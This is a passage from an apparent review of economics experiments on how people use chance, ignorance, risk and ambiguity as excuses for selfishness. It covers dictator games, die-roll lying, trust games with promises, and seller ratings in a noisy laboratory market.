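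Tho Pesch used a different excuse in four experiments with 2,147 participants. Each person chose between a selfish option and a generous one, each with a charity attached. When the charities differed, someone who took the selfish option might just have preferred its charity, an excuse that wasn't available when the charities were the same. People gave less when they had the excuse. But tho Pesch attributes the effect to a relaxation of social norms, meaning that people may have seen the selfish choice as more acceptable, and not only as better hidden. The same could be true of the computer treatment, where a dictator might feel that fairness matters less because a machine may decide the game anyway.

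### Copying the unfair split that chance might impose

To separate hiding from a general feeling that selfishness is acceptable, an experiment needs a disguise that fits only one choice. Andreoni and Bernheim provided one in the game described earlier, where chance secretly imposes a low share, x₀, with a known probability p. Their model describes the satisfaction of a dictator who gives away a share x of the money:

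U = F(1 − x, m) + t · G(x − ½)

The first term depends on the money the dictator keeps, 1 − x, and on the dictator's social image, m. The second term covers fairness. G is highest at an equal split and falls as the split becomes less equal in either direction, while t is how much the dictator cares about fairness. Nobody else can observe t, so the audience must infer it from the amount the recipient gets, and that inference is m.

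When chance plays no part, dictators who care more about fairness give more, partly to distinguish themselves from those who care less. They can't do this by giving more than half, because the split would become unequal again, so the most fair-minded dictators all give exactly half. Almost nobody should give slightly less than half, since that would save very little money and reveal that the dictator was not among the most fair-minded.

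When chance sometimes imposes x₀, the least fair-minded dictators choose to give x₀ too. Dictators who care somewhat more about fairness can then give less without being mistaken for selfish people, because fewer selfish people are imitating them. As p rises, the model predicts that more people will give x₀ and fewer will give half.

Andreoni and Bernheim tested this with 120 economics undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, with $20 to divide in each pair. The low amount was $0 for 30 pairs and $1 for 29. Each dictator made choices with p, the probability that chance would set the amount, equal to 0, 25%, 50% and 75%. At the end, everyone in the room learned who the dictators were and how much each recipient had received, but not whether chance had set the amount.

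Two features of the design address other explanations. In pilot sessions, dictators who knew that chance would favour them compensated by giving more when the decision was theirs, so in the main experiment chance was as likely to give the recipient nearly everything as nearly nothing. Dictators also chose only after learning that their choice would count, so they could not excuse a selfish choice by saying it probably wouldn't matter.

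The table shows what dictators chose to give when the low amount was $1. It leaves out the few who gave some other amount.

| Amount given, out of $20 | Chance never intervened | Chance intervened 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 17% | 10% |
| $1 | 3% | 48% |
| $10 | 69% | 34% |

The move to $1 is the most informative result because dictators in the $1 group could have kept the whole $20 if chance had merely made them feel freer to be selfish. Instead, almost half of them gave up a dollar to match the amount that chance might have imposed. In the group where chance might impose $0, no dictator gave $1 at any probability, while the share giving nothing grew from 30% and the share giving half fell from 57%.

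This disguise was much better than the one in the computer treatment. When chance decided 75% of games, it gave the recipient $1 in 37.5% of all games, and dictators chose $1 in 48% of the remaining quarter, or 12% of all games. An observer who saw a recipient get $1 would therefore have been right to blame chance about 76% of the time.

Choices shifted most when the excuse was first introduced. Across both groups, copying the low amount became significantly more common when p, the probability of an accident, rose from 0 to 25% and again when it rose to 50%, but not when it rose from 50% to 75%.

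One limit of the experiment is that the dictators faced an audience of fellow students who would know their names, a setup meant to heighten their concern about appearances. Another is that each dictator saw all four probabilities and may have guessed what the researchers expected. That guess would not easily explain why one group gathered at $0 and the other at $1, because no dictator saw both versions. Only 7 of the 59 dictators clearly departed from the model by giving more when the excuse became stronger.

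### Pretending that the pie is small

A proposer can also disguise a low offer by pretending there is little money to share. Werner Güth, Steffen Huck and Peter Ockenfels described this in 1996 as hiding behind a small cake. In their ultimatum games, the responder knew how likely the sum was to be large or small but not which it was. Spiekermann reports that some proposers appeared to use this disguise, but that most of the evidence from ultimatum games is anecdotal.

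The newspaper experiment by Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner, described earlier, tested the same disguise in a dictator game. Hiding the true sum from recipients raised the share of dictators who gave exactly €500 out of €3,000 by 5 percentage points. That gift is one-sixth of the money, an odd share to choose unless the dictator wants it to pass for half of €1,000.

The share who gave €500 or less rose from 10.4% when recipients would learn the sum to 14.8% when they wouldn't. The share who gave less than €500 barely changed, going from 7.8% to 7.2%. The extra gifts of exactly €500 therefore seem to have come mainly from dictators who would otherwise have given more, not less, so the disguise cost recipients money.

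An increase of 5 points is small compared with the 45-point increase in gifts of $1 in Wisconsin. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The newspaper's readers took part online, with a stranger as their only audience, and knew that the organisers would pay just one randomly chosen pair. The students in Wisconsin were about to face a room full of people, and people may care much more about having cover when they have to face those they have shortchanged.

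### Private die rolls

In die-roll experiments, a participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and higher numbers earn more money. Chance gives liars almost perfect cover, because every number is possible and nobody can prove that any one report is false. Researchers can detect lying only across a group, by comparing the reports with what fair dice would produce.

*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), by Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond, combined data from 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants and found that people on average passed up about three-quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. With a payment of $1 for each spot on the die, honest reports would average $3.50. If nothing discouraged lying, everyone would report a six and receive $6. Passing up three-quarters of the difference would put the average at about $4.13.

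Some people also lie without claiming the maximum payoff. In a widely used version that Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi published in 2013, a 5 paid the most and a 6 paid nothing. About 35% of participants reported a 5 and 27% reported a 4, although honest reports would have produced about 17% of each. Someone who falsely reports a 4 gives up money for a less suspicious number, much as the Wisconsin dictators gave $1 instead of nothing. Cover weakens the wish to appear honest but not the wish to be honest, the two motives that Abeler and colleagues concluded best explain the data.

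People may find it easier to lie when they could have made an honest mistake. PsyPost's *Ambiguous situations make it easier to justify ethical transgressions* describes an experiment in which Andrea Pittarello and colleagues showed participants six dice at once and tracked their gaze. They concluded that in ambiguous settings people attend to tempting information, which then shapes their lies.

In die-roll experiments, participants who misreport a roll are lying, usually at the researcher's expense rather than another participant's. A dictator game lets someone keep money at another participant's expense without saying anything untrue. A rival who breaks an agreement and falsely calls it an accident both harms the other party and lies, so reluctance to lie may deter some people who would have taken the money silently.

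### How many people use deniability, and how far they go

Most of these experiments compare groups, so they show how the average changes but not which people changed their behavior. In the original study by Kuang and colleagues, about a quarter of dictators were selfish without an excuse, and tho Pesch notes that roughly a third were still fair when they had one. The remaining 40% or so may have responded to the excuse.

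*Wigglers and the Willing* measured each participant's response using three versions of a dictator game. In the first, participants divided money between themselves and another person. In the second, they did the same with plausible deniability. In the third, they divided money between two other people, which shows what someone thinks is right when their own money is not involved. In each version, the researchers recorded the point at which the participant switched from one kind of split to another. A higher point indicated more self-interest.

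The main experiment had 376 participants in Colombia and 274 in the United States, and replications in both countries added 641. A sizeable minority took more when they had deniability. The amounts were small, especially in the United States.

Only 8% of participants took a little extra openly and more under cover, although the averages suggested that this was typical. Roughly a third made the same division in all three versions, so neither their own interest nor the excuse moved them. Others favoured themselves openly and didn't need deniability. A further group looked as principled as the first third when their choice was visible but took more when it was hidden. An excuse therefore won't necessarily tempt a stranger, and the people it does tempt may be hard to recognise beforehand, because they behave in the open like people it doesn't tempt.

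Small amounts per person are compatible with the large swings in the earlier experiments. A dictator who must choose between $6 for themselves and an equal split at $5 each cannot take just 30 cents extra. If they are almost indifferent, a slight change in how the choice looks may make them switch to the $6, and the recipient then loses $4. When people can choose any amount, the same change may shift only a few cents. The harm done under cover therefore depends partly on whether people can defect by small amounts.

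## Experiments on excuses people make to themselves

Dictators in the Wisconsin experiment had to face a room full of people. In other experiments, nobody could connect a choice with the person who made it, yet people still took more when they had an excuse. They may have been making the excuse to themselves. Uncertainty about how a choice affects someone else may let a person take the extra money and still believe that they are fair, when they want both.

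### How not knowing can protect a self-image

In Grossman and van der Weele's model, people judge themselves by their actions, as an outsider would, and take that judgment into account when they choose.

This example uses invented numbers and the hidden-payoff game, in which option A always pays the dictator $1 more than option B but has a 50% chance of leaving the recipient with $1 instead of $5. Suppose that out of every ten dictators, one doesn't care about the recipient, three care a little and would pay 40 cents for the recipient to get $5 instead of $1, and six care a lot and would pay $2. Everyone would also pay 80 cents to be certain that they are not the uncaring type, and proportionally less to be less sure.

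- When the conflict is in plain view, a dictator who cares a little chooses B. This costs $1, but it is worth 40 cents for the recipient's sake and 80 cents in self-image, because only the uncaring dictator chooses A.
- When the payoffs are hidden, looking would lead the same dictator to choose B half the time, at an average cost of 50 cents. Choosing A without looking saves that money. The recipient then gets $1 half the time, which bothers the dictator by 20 cents on average.
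- Not looking also damages the dictator's self-image, but only partly. The uncaring dictator doesn't look either, so three of the four who stay ignorant care a little. Being 75% sure instead of certain costs 20 cents.
- Not looking therefore leaves the dictator 10 cents better off, and someone who would have been fair in plain view takes the $6.

The six who care a lot still look, because ignorance would save them only 50 cents and they value their concern for the recipient at $1. Four dictators in ten now choose A when the interests conflict, compared with one in ten when the payoffs were visible.

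Not looking works as an excuse only because fairly decent people do it too. If just one dictator cared a little, half of those who didn't look would be uncaring. Not looking would then lower that dictator's self-image by the equivalent of 40 cents, and looking would be the better choice.

The model makes a demanding assumption about memory. Dictators must judge themselves by what they did and not by why they did it, since anyone who remembers thinking "I'd rather not know" has little excuse. Some behaviour does fit the model, though. In their review *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) cite experiments in which people stayed ignorant even when it cost them money, which someone who was merely indifferent would not do. They also report that people readily look at the information when ignorance no longer serves as an excuse.

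### Using risk as a reason to keep the money

People give less to a charity when their gift is more likely to achieve nothing. They may be responding sensibly to that risk, or they may be using it as an excuse not to give. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, designed an experiment to tell these two explanations apart.

One hundred Stanford students made anonymous choices about money for themselves and money for the American Red Cross, knowing that one of their choices would count. Exley first found the amount for the Red Cross that each student valued as much as $10 for themselves. The average was about $17. The students then compared lotteries with guaranteed payments. Some lotteries could pay the student $10, and others could pay the Red Cross the equivalent amount. Each lottery had a stated probability of paying, between 5% and 95%, and otherwise paid nothing.

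| | Certain payment to the student | Certain payment to the Red Cross |
|---|---|---|
| **Lottery for the student** | no conflict | conflict |
| **Lottery for the Red Cross** | conflict | no conflict |

When the lottery and the certain payment go to the same recipient, students have no use for an excuse, because neither choice lets them keep money at the charity's expense. Dislike of risk and any special worry about risks to charities should still affect these choices. If students respond differently to the same lottery once their own money is the alternative, dislike of risk cannot explain the difference.

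Without a conflict, students treated the two kinds of lottery almost the same, and a 50% risk of getting nothing reduced the value of either by about half. With a conflict, the same risk reduced the value of the Red Cross lottery by 60% but the value of the student's own lottery by only 40%. The contrast was greatest for tiny risks. A 5% chance that the Red Cross would get nothing cut the value of its lottery by 8% when the alternative was money for the Red Cross, and by 32% when the alternative was money for the student.

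For example, suppose a student values $16 for the Red Cross as much as $10 for themselves. If they responded to risk as the average student did, they would value a 95% chance of $16 for the Red Cross as much as a certain $14.72 for the Red Cross. At that rate, the chance should be worth $9.20 for themselves. But when the alternative was money for themselves, they would give up the chance for $6.80.

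Averaged over all the probabilities, a conflict lowered students' valuations of the Red Cross lotteries by about 10 percentage points and raised valuations of their own lotteries by about 5. Suspicion that the Red Cross would waste the money, or that the experimenter would rig the draw against it, might explain the drop but not the rise, because neither suspicion would make students more tolerant of risk to themselves.

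These figures come from 57 students. Another 42 would not give up $10 to send the Red Cross $30, so Exley could not find the donation they valued as much as $10 for themselves. Including them with an assumed figure of $30 makes the effect much larger, but the assumption itself creates part of the increase, since someone who prefers $10 to a certain $30 for charity will also put a low value on a chance of $30 for charity. The smaller estimate is safer, and it describes people who care about the charity at least somewhat. Exley also ran a version with 44 students in which the money went to another participant instead of a charity, and the effect was at least as large.

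About 65% of the 57 students shifted their valuations in their own favour on average. Exley then had everyone play a hidden-payoff game with the Red Cross as recipient. A quarter of them chose the fair option when they could see the conflict, but when the payoffs were hidden, they declined to look and took the extra dollar. A conflict with their own interests led these students to mark down risky gifts by about 15 points, compared with about 6 points among students who looked and were fair. The group is small, but the overlap is informative because the two excuses have little in common. A student who doesn't look may never learn whether the choice was selfish, while one who turns down a risky gift knows who gets the money.

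### Reading unclear odds favourably

The students in Exley's experiment knew the odds, so they could give a risk too much weight but could not easily misjudge its size. When people don't know the odds, they can also persuade themselves that a selfish choice does little harm.

In *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, Haisley and Weber (2010) had dictators choose between a fairly equal split and an unfair one. The unfair split was less generous and made the recipient's payment depend on a lottery with a 50% chance of success. Some dictators knew the odds, while others faced an ambiguous lottery, whose odds they did not know. The true distribution of outcomes was the same in both cases.

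Dictators chose the unfair split more often when the odds of the recipient's lottery were unknown. People usually dislike ambiguous odds, so dictators who judged the recipient's lottery as they would judge their own should have been more reluctant to impose an ambiguous one. Dictators also overestimated what the recipient would receive on average. An earlier draft, *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness* (Haisley and Weber, 2005), reports that they did so even when they were paid for accurate estimates, which makes it less likely that they were only pretending to be optimistic.

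The extra unfairness disappeared when dictators had already formed a view of ambiguity before their own interests were at stake. That first view was negative, and they apparently found it hard to become optimistic once optimism would benefit them. Vague promises, including AI developers' safety commitments, may allow the same kind of sincere but convenient interpretation unless the parties agree on what the terms mean before anyone has a reason to interpret them in their own favor.

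It is less clear that ambiguity makes a better excuse than ordinary risk. In a later experiment on charitable giving, Villeval and co-authors found that excuses mattered about equally under both. Ambiguity about what a donation would cost the giver led to more excuse-making than ambiguity about its benefits.

### How often people choose not to know

The largest body of evidence on self-excuses comes from the hidden-payoff game and its variants. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 56 treatment effects from 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Forty percent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points as a result. If the whole drop came from people who avoided the information, roughly two in five of them would otherwise have been generous. The rest would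 have been selfish anyway or did no harm by not looking.

Grossman and Hua pooled 14 published studies that used the hidden-payoff game itself. In these, 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant, almost exactly the rate Kuang and colleagues originally reported. But the rates in individual studies ranged from 16% to 73%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting. Studies with Norwegian participants, donations or trust games found no effect.

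Small changes to the procedure explain some of this spread. In a 2014 experiment by Zachary Grossman, far fewer participants stayed ignorant when they had to say whether they wanted to see the information, and fewer still when it appeared unless they declined it. Moving the decision to look onto its own screen also reduced ignorance substantially in an experiment Grossman and co-authors published in 2025. Still, some dictators in Larson and Capra's small replication chose ignorance even though they had to decide whether to look.

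### Excuses and plain inattention

Someone who doesn't click a button to reveal information may be protecting their self-image or may just be in a hurry. Researchers have often estimated the role of excuses by subtracting the share of people who are selfish in plain view from the share who avoid information. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, argue that this estimate can be too low or too high. It leaves out selfish people who avoid looking so they can feel better about a choice they would make anyway. Generous people may skip the button out of laziness and then take the extra money, and the estimate wrongly includes them as excuse-seekers.

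Exley and Kessler instead compared the usual game with one in which the decision-maker's payoff went to another participant, so the decision-maker was choosing payments for two strangers. The options and the button were the same, but there was no selfish choice to excuse. The table shows how many participants avoided the information in each version, and what share of the avoidance in the usual game disappeared when they had nothing to gain.

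| Participants | Own money at stake | Only strangers' money at stake | Part due to image concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, first study | 67% | 55% | 19% |
| Online, second study | 72% | 55% | 24% |
| Online, third study | 65% | 52% | 22% |
| University of Pennsylvania students | 62% | 41% | 34% |

The older subtraction method would have attributed 51% to 56% of the information avoidance in the online studies to image concerns. If the new estimates also applied to the 44% of dictators who stayed ignorant in the original experiment, only about 8% to 15% of all dictators in that experiment would have been avoiding information to protect their image.

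The remaining avoidance had several causes. When Exley and Kessler changed the payoffs so that the two strangers' interests no longer conflicted, avoidance fell by another 7 to 12 percentage points, which suggests that some people dislike having to choose between others or learning bad news. In a version where no option paid the decision-maker more than the other, avoidance fell from 47% to 25% when people had to say whether they wanted to look. Still, few participants were indifferent to others, since 98% chose the option that was better for both players when they could see which one it was.

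In the three online studies, about a third of participants chose the selfish option when they could see the conflict, and 53% to 59% did when they could avoid seeing it. The recipient loses the same amount whatever the motive for not looking, but the motive matters for the remedy, because a reminder to look may be enough for a careless person but not for someone who is glad not to know.

In a second paper, *Motivated Errors*, Exley and Kessler (2024) report that people may justify their behaviour by appealing to confusion or the possibility of an honest mistake. An earlier version, with 5,432 participants, describes addition errors that arose when they helped to justify selfishness and disappeared when there was nothing selfish to justify. The experiments also covered two familiar reasoning errors, anchoring on an irrelevant number and treating overlapping pieces of evidence as independent.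 Selfish motives made these errors worse in some cases and milder in others, so self-interest did not always make people's reasoning worse.

Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister, in *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, reproduced every reported result from the original data and code. They also found significant limitations in the materials, such as poorly annotated code and ambiguous variable names.

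Motivated carelessness does not raise the estimates in the table. If people were careless only when they gained from it, they should have become more careful when choosing for strangers, and the comparison would already have counted that difference as an excuse. The avoidance that remained among people with nothing to gain is hard to explain as selfishness.

### What people see first

In the usual hidden-payoff game, dictators see their own payoffs before they decide whether to look at the recipient's. In *First Show Me the Money*, Moradi and Nesterov (2017) reversed this order with 628 students in Berlin. Dictators knew that one option would pay them €6 and the other €5, but they didn't learn which was which until they had decided whether to look at the recipient's payoffs.

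When all the payoffs were visible, 29% of dictators chose the selfish option. In the usual hidden-payoff game 58% did, but only 33% did when the order was reversed. Reversing the order also raised the share who looked at the hidden payoffs from 66% to 85%. The draft is preliminary, and its abstract gives 25% rather than 33% for selfish choices under the reversed order, but both figures are far below 58%.

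Moradi and Nesterov argue that image concerns cannot explain why the order matters, because a dictator who wants to avoid an awkward choice can foresee it in either order and should be equally reluctant to look. They suggest instead that seeing one's own payoff first draws attention to the money and makes people temporarily less generous.

This is a serious problem for a model in which people plan their ignorance in advance. It is less serious for a looser account in which people look for an excuse only when they face a specific temptation, because in the reversed order they decide before they face one. The priming explanation also complicates Exley and Kessler's estimates. Participants who chose for strangers never saw a larger payoff for themselves, so some of the difference that Exley and Kessler attribute to image concerns could come from seeing the money.

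In another treatment, dictators saw the recipient's payoffs and could choose whether to learn their own. About three in ten declined, and at least four in five of those chose the option that was better for the recipient. They may have wanted to avoid a painful choice or temptation. Grossman and Hua describe this generous ignorance as rare and fragile, but it shows that people who avoid information are not always looking for an excuse to be selfish.

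### An idea with several meanings

Some of the disagreement comes from the idea of moral wiggle room itself. Kuang and colleagues defined it by the lack of a clear, commonly known link between a person's choice and its result. They said it had an effect because people had an excuse, felt less obliged to give, or saw the norm of fairness as less binding, though they allowed for other mechanisms. These explanations differ, since a dictator who cannot be identified may expect to escape blame but still think selfishness just as wrong as before.

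A theory that allows any of these motives is hard to refute, because almost any fall in generosity will fit one of them. A more testable version would define wiggle room by how hard it is to infer a person's intentions, and would measure separately whether people expected less damage to their reputation, expected to feel less guilty, or thought others would find the selfish choice more acceptable. Exley's anonymous choices make the reputation explanation unlikely, but they do not distinguish between the other two.

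People's beliefs about others seem to affect whether they choose to stay ignorant. Hua (2025), in *Belief Elicitation as Behavioral Design*, reports that 62% of participants chose not to look in one study, compared with 32% in another where participants first estimated how many others had chosen to look. The studies may have differed in other ways, so Hua planned a randomised experiment. One group would make the estimate before deciding whether to look, another would make it afterwards, and a third would first answer an unrelated question. If the first group looked more often than the other two, that would be evidence that thinking about what others do makes ignorance harder to excuse.

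## Experiments with trust, promises and seller ratings

The dictator in a dictator game owes the recipient nothing, but in an agreement one side has usually relied on the other, which may make an excuse harder to use. Economists study this reliance with the trust game, in which one player, the truster, can hand money to another, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies the money, and the trustee decides whether to send some of it back.

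### Repaying trust when a computer may choose

Van der Weele and colleagues ran a trust game in which a computer cut in on slow trustees, as it had on slow dictators in the dictator game. Each player started with 20 tokens, worth €3 in total. Transfers tripled, so a truster who sent all 20 gave the trustee another 60. The trustee could return 40, which left both players with 40, or return nothing, which left the trustee with 80 and the truster with 0. If the truster sent 10 tokens, the choice was between 30 each and 50 for the trustee with 10 for the truster. As in the dictator game, the other player never learned whether a person or the computer had made the choice.

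The experiment had 256 participants, including 64 trustees who had the excuse and 64 who did not. The two groups returned the money about equally often. The p-value for the difference was 0.85 after the small transfer and 0.59 after the large one. Trusters sent about as much in both versions, so they seem to have expected this.

With 64 trustees in each group, the experiment had roughly a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the original dictator game, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. If half of the trustees would have kept the money without an excuse, and having an excuse raised that share by 10 percentage points, the difference would have been statistically significant less than one time in five.

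The same people also played a game in which one player could take up to 20 of the other's 40 tokens, and the victim could pay to punish the taker. The excuse made no significant difference there either, but its effect in that game is hard to predict. A victim who wanted to save money could blame the computer for not punishing, while a victim who wanted revenge but was ashamed of it could blame the computer for punishing. The two effects might have cancelled out.

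### When betrayal gains little and costs a lot

Regner found a large effect with smaller sums. As in the original dictator game, the trustee chose either 5 for each player or 6 for the trustee and 1 for the truster. If the truster refused to play, both players got 2. The table shows how many trustees made the selfish choice in the first round.

| Trustee's excuse | Selfish choices |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 16 (6%) |
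| A computer cuts in on slow trustees | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| A computer overrules half of all trustees | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| The selfish split needs a second trustee's agreement | 9 of 20 (45%) |

In a dictator version with the same payoffs and no excuse, a third of participants were selfish. So being trusted made people much fairer when their choice was visible, but this effect disappeared when they had an excuse.

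The version in which the computer overruled half of the trustees, whether they decided quickly or slowly, most closely resembles noise in a repeated game. Blaming the computer was also a fairly believable excuse, because in 25% of games chance would leave the truster with a payoff of 1, and trustees chose that result in about 19%.

These groups are very small, though. In two-sided exact tests, the p-value is about 0.03 for no excuse versus the slow-trustee excuse and about 0.08 for no excuse versus being overruled at random. Both comparisons rely on a baseline in which only one person was selfish. When participants played again in new roles, 3 of 16 trustees were selfish without an excuse.

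The two experiments used almost the same timer, so the timer can't explain why their results differ. The payoffs might. Regner's trustees gained 1 by costing the truster 4. Few people will openly do that much harm for so little, but many may be willing to do it if they have an excuse. In the experiment by van der Weele and colleagues, a trustee who kept everything after a full transfer gained €6 and cost the truster €6. With those payoffs, more of the people who are willing to betray a truster may do so openly, leaving fewer who would do it only with an excuse. Neither experiment varied the payoffs, so this explanation is a guess.

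### Choosing an unreliable way to pay

In *Actions and the self*, Regner and Matthey (2017) observed the same people with and without an excuse. The 128 participants stated how much they would return for each amount a truster might send. They did this first for returns certain to arrive, then for returns with a 10% or 20% chance of failing. Half of the sessions added a 50% chance. If a return failed, the trustee kept the money, and the truster learned only the outcome.

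A trustee who simply wanted to share had little reason to react to this risk, because a failed return cost the trustee nothing and each euro that reached the truster still cost one euro. Yet about twice as many trustees reduced their returns under risk as increased them. Some of those who increased them may have wanted to make up for the expected losses, and others may have enjoyed making a generous offer that they might not have to pay for.

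Participants then learned that they could choose the risk of failure themselves. Someone who planned to return €20 in every case could gain €4 on average by choosing the 20% risk, all at the truster's expense. According to Regner, 40% of those who reciprocated when returns were certain used the available excuses. Those who picked a risky option took advantage of noise that they had chosen themselves.

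It is less clear whom the trustees were trying to convince. The instructions did not make it plain that trusters would know a return could fail, so some trustees may have wanted an excuse to give themselves rather than the truster.

### Promises that bad luck can break

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg studied promises in 2006 with a trust game in which a bad result could come from shirking or from bad luck. If the truster stayed out, both players got $5. If the truster went in, the trustee could take $14 and leave the truster with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, in which case the truster had a five-in-six chance of getting $12 and otherwise got nothing. A truster who got nothing could not tell whether the trustee had rolled.

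Without messages, 44% of trustees chose to roll. When trustees could first write to the truster, 67% did, and the share of trusters who went in rose from 56% to 74%. The die was an equally good excuse in both cases, so writing to the truster, often to make a promise, changed behaviour even though a broken promise would have gone undetected. A truster who got nothing would still have been right to suspect the trustee, because at those rates the trustee's failure to roll accounts for 88% of such results without messages and 75% with them.

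Charness and Dufwenberg attributed the effect to guilt, arguing that people dislike giving others less than they believe they expect. Christoph Vanberg tested this in 2008 by sometimes giving participants a new partner, who had received promises from someone else. Participants kept their own promises but did little to honour a stranger's, although they knew the new partner might expect just as much. This suggests that people care about keeping their word for its own sake. Either motive would limit the use of noise as cover for defection, since neither depends on getting caught.

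To measure cover itself, an experiment also has to vary what the truster finds out. Steven Tadelis did this in a similar game, in work dated 2011. In only one of the two versions would the truster learn whether a bad result came from the trustee's choice or from chance. Trustees were more trustworthy in that version, and trusters were more willing to trust them. The truster could not act on the information, so fear of punishment cannot explain the difference.

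That result is hard to reconcile with van der Weele and colleagues' 2014 conclusion that image concerns are not a key driver of reciprocal behaviour. Their experiment was larger than Regner's, but it had only one kind of excuse, and trustees hardly ever let the computer decide. A truster who got nothing back could have been almost certain that the trustee had chosen to return nothing, and some trustees may have realised that the excuse was unconvincing. On balance, being trusted or having made a promise probably makes people less inclined to use an excuse, but it does not stop all of them.

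### A market in which chance alters the goods

Unlike trusters in these games, who couldn't punish a trustee for keeping the money, buyers in an online market can punish a seller by leaving a bad rating, which warns later buyers. In *Inflated Reputations*, Bolton, Kusterer and Mans (2019) built a laboratory market to see what happens to ratings when buyers can't be sure who is to blame for a poor delivery. Most of the figures below come from Mans's doctoral thesis, *Trust in Markets* (2015), which reports an earlier version of the study in detail.

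The market had 120 participants in Cologne, who traded for 45 rounds and switched between buying and selling. In each round, a seller announced a quality between 0% and 100% and secretly chose the quality to ship, which cost the seller one token per percentage point. Two buyers saw the announcement and the seller's average rating, then bid. A perfect item was worth between 100 and 300 tokens to a buyer, and an imperfect one was worth proportionally less. After delivery, the winning bidder could pay one token to rate the seller from 1 to 5.

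Half of the participants traded in a market without noise, where buyers received exactly what sellers had shipped. For the other half, chance raised or lowered the quality of half of all deliveries, usually by no more than 12 points. Neither the buyer nor the seller learned whether this had happened.

In the noisy market, a seller who promised the typical 86% and shipped it would still fall short about 24% of the time, but by more than a fifth only about 2% of the time. Buyers therefore had good reason to doubt a seller's guilt after a small shortfall but not after a large one, and their ratings reflected this. The table covers the first 35 rounds.

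| Quality the buyer received | Average rating, no noise | Average rating, noise | No rating left, no noise | No rating left, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than promised | 4.4 | 4.4 | 14% | 51% |
| As promised | 4.6 | 4.5 | 39% | 41% |
| Up to 20% less | 2.5 | 3.0 | 31% | 51% |
| More than 20% less | 1.1 | 1.2 | 9% | 24% |

Leniency in this market meant leaving a kinder rating or none at all. After a small shortfall, noise raised the average rating by half a point, and half of the buyers left no rating. Some of these missing ratings may have had little to do with leniency, because buyers also became less likely to leave a rating after pleasant surprises. They may have left none because they did not know whether the seller deserved the credit or the blame.

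Most of this leniency was undeserved. In the noisy market, sellers shipped at least what they had promised in 34% of auctions. Bad luck would have produced a small shortfall in about a fifth of those, or 7% of all auctions. In another 40%, sellers deliberately shipped up to 20% less than promised. Even though luck hid some of the deliberate shortfalls, roughly four in five of the small shortfalls that buyers saw must have been deliberate.

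### What sellers did with the doubt

Sellers made almost the same promises in the markets with and without noise, averaging 86% or 87%. They shipped 76% on average without noise and 67% with it. The share who shipped at least what they had promised fell from 70% to 34%, mainly because far more sellers cheated slightly. Shortfalls of up to 20% rose from 15% to 40% of auctions, and the average seller in that group shipped about 9 percentage points less than promised. Larger shortfalls rose from 15% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

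The fall in average quality is also less certain than the fall in kept promises. Participants traded only within groups of six, so each market had ten independent groups. Comparing the group averages for shipped quality gives a p-value of 0.17.

In the market without noise, a seller who had kept the last promise earned 52 tokens in the next sale, compared with 37 for a seller who had broken it. In the noisy market, the figures were 47 and 45. Without noise, a rating well below a dishonest seller's average made that seller more likely to be honest in the following round, but with noise this effect was too weak to distinguish from zero.

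The average price was hardly lower in the noisy market than in the market without noise, at 123 tokens compared with 128, but the buyer's profit per sale dropped from 48 tokens to 33. Sellers' profit rose slightly, from 49 to 53. Judging by their bids, 34% of buyers in the noisy market expected better quality than the seller had shipped, compared with 21% in the other market. Buyers relied on a seller's average rating about as much in both markets, although the ratings were less reliable in the noisy one.

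### How much of the damage came from leniency

Noise would have weakened the ratings even if buyers had stayed strict, because it makes honest and dishonest deliveries look more alike. A rough calculation can separate the effects of noise and leniency on a seller's incentives. Suppose a seller promises 86% quality and considers shipping 77%. The expected penalty for this small shortfall is the chance of getting a rating multiplied by how far that rating falls below the average for goods that arrive as promised.

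- Without noise, the penalty is 69% × 2.1, or about 1.5 rating points.
- With noise and equally strict buyers, cheating adds only about 1.1 points to the expected penalty, because honest sellers sometimes get bad ratings and cheats sometimes escape them.
- With noise and the ratings that buyers actually gave, cheating adds about 0.6 points.

By this measure, leniency reduced the penalty by more than noise did. The calculation counts silence as leniency and assumes that ratings depend only on the size of the shortfall. It also describes the incentive sellers faced, not how they responded.

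Noise lowered the chance that a seller with an average rating of 4 would keep the next promise from 87% to 59%. Most of this drop would have occurred even if the ratings had been just as informative as without noise, because the noisy market had fewer honest sellers. The overall fall in kept promises, from 70% to 34%, would by itself reduce the 87% to about 60%.

A better measure is how much the ratings improved predictions. Bolton and colleagues used each seller's average rating to predict whether the seller would keep a promise. They were right in 79% of cases without noise and 71% with it. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right about 70% and 66% of the time, so the ratings improved accuracy by about 9 percentage points without noise and 5 with it.

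Bolton and colleagues also ran simulations to test whether careless rating could explain the results. They added random errors to the ratings from the market without noise, but even very large errors did not lower the predicted honesty of sellers as much as the noisy market had. Adding half a point to the ratings of sellers who had fallen slightly short lowered predicted honesty only a little, because few sellers in that market had fallen short. In another simulation, they estimated how the stricter buyers would have rated the deliveries in the noisy market.

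The published article, *Inflated Reputations*, concludes that leniency made the ratings less informative and, combined with the uncertainty, made sellers less trustworthy. The claim about sellers is harder to establish because the simulations take sellers' shipments as given, so they can't show how many sellers would have kept their promises if buyers had been stricter.

Many sellers in the noisy market were already shipping slightly too little in the first five rounds, before they had much experience of how buyers would rate them. They may have expected leniency, or they may have used the noise as an excuse, as dictators do in one-shot dictator games. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by keeping the noise and having a computer assign the ratings, with a strict rule in some sessions and a lenient one in others.

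Buyers lost almost nothing by being lenient. Leaving no rating even saved a token, and a seller never met the same buyer in two consecutive rounds. Leniency mainly hurt later buyers, who relied on ratings that other people had inflated. A lenient player with a fixed partner, however, bears the losses personally and can stop being lenient when they become too large.

### Why the market and the trust games differ

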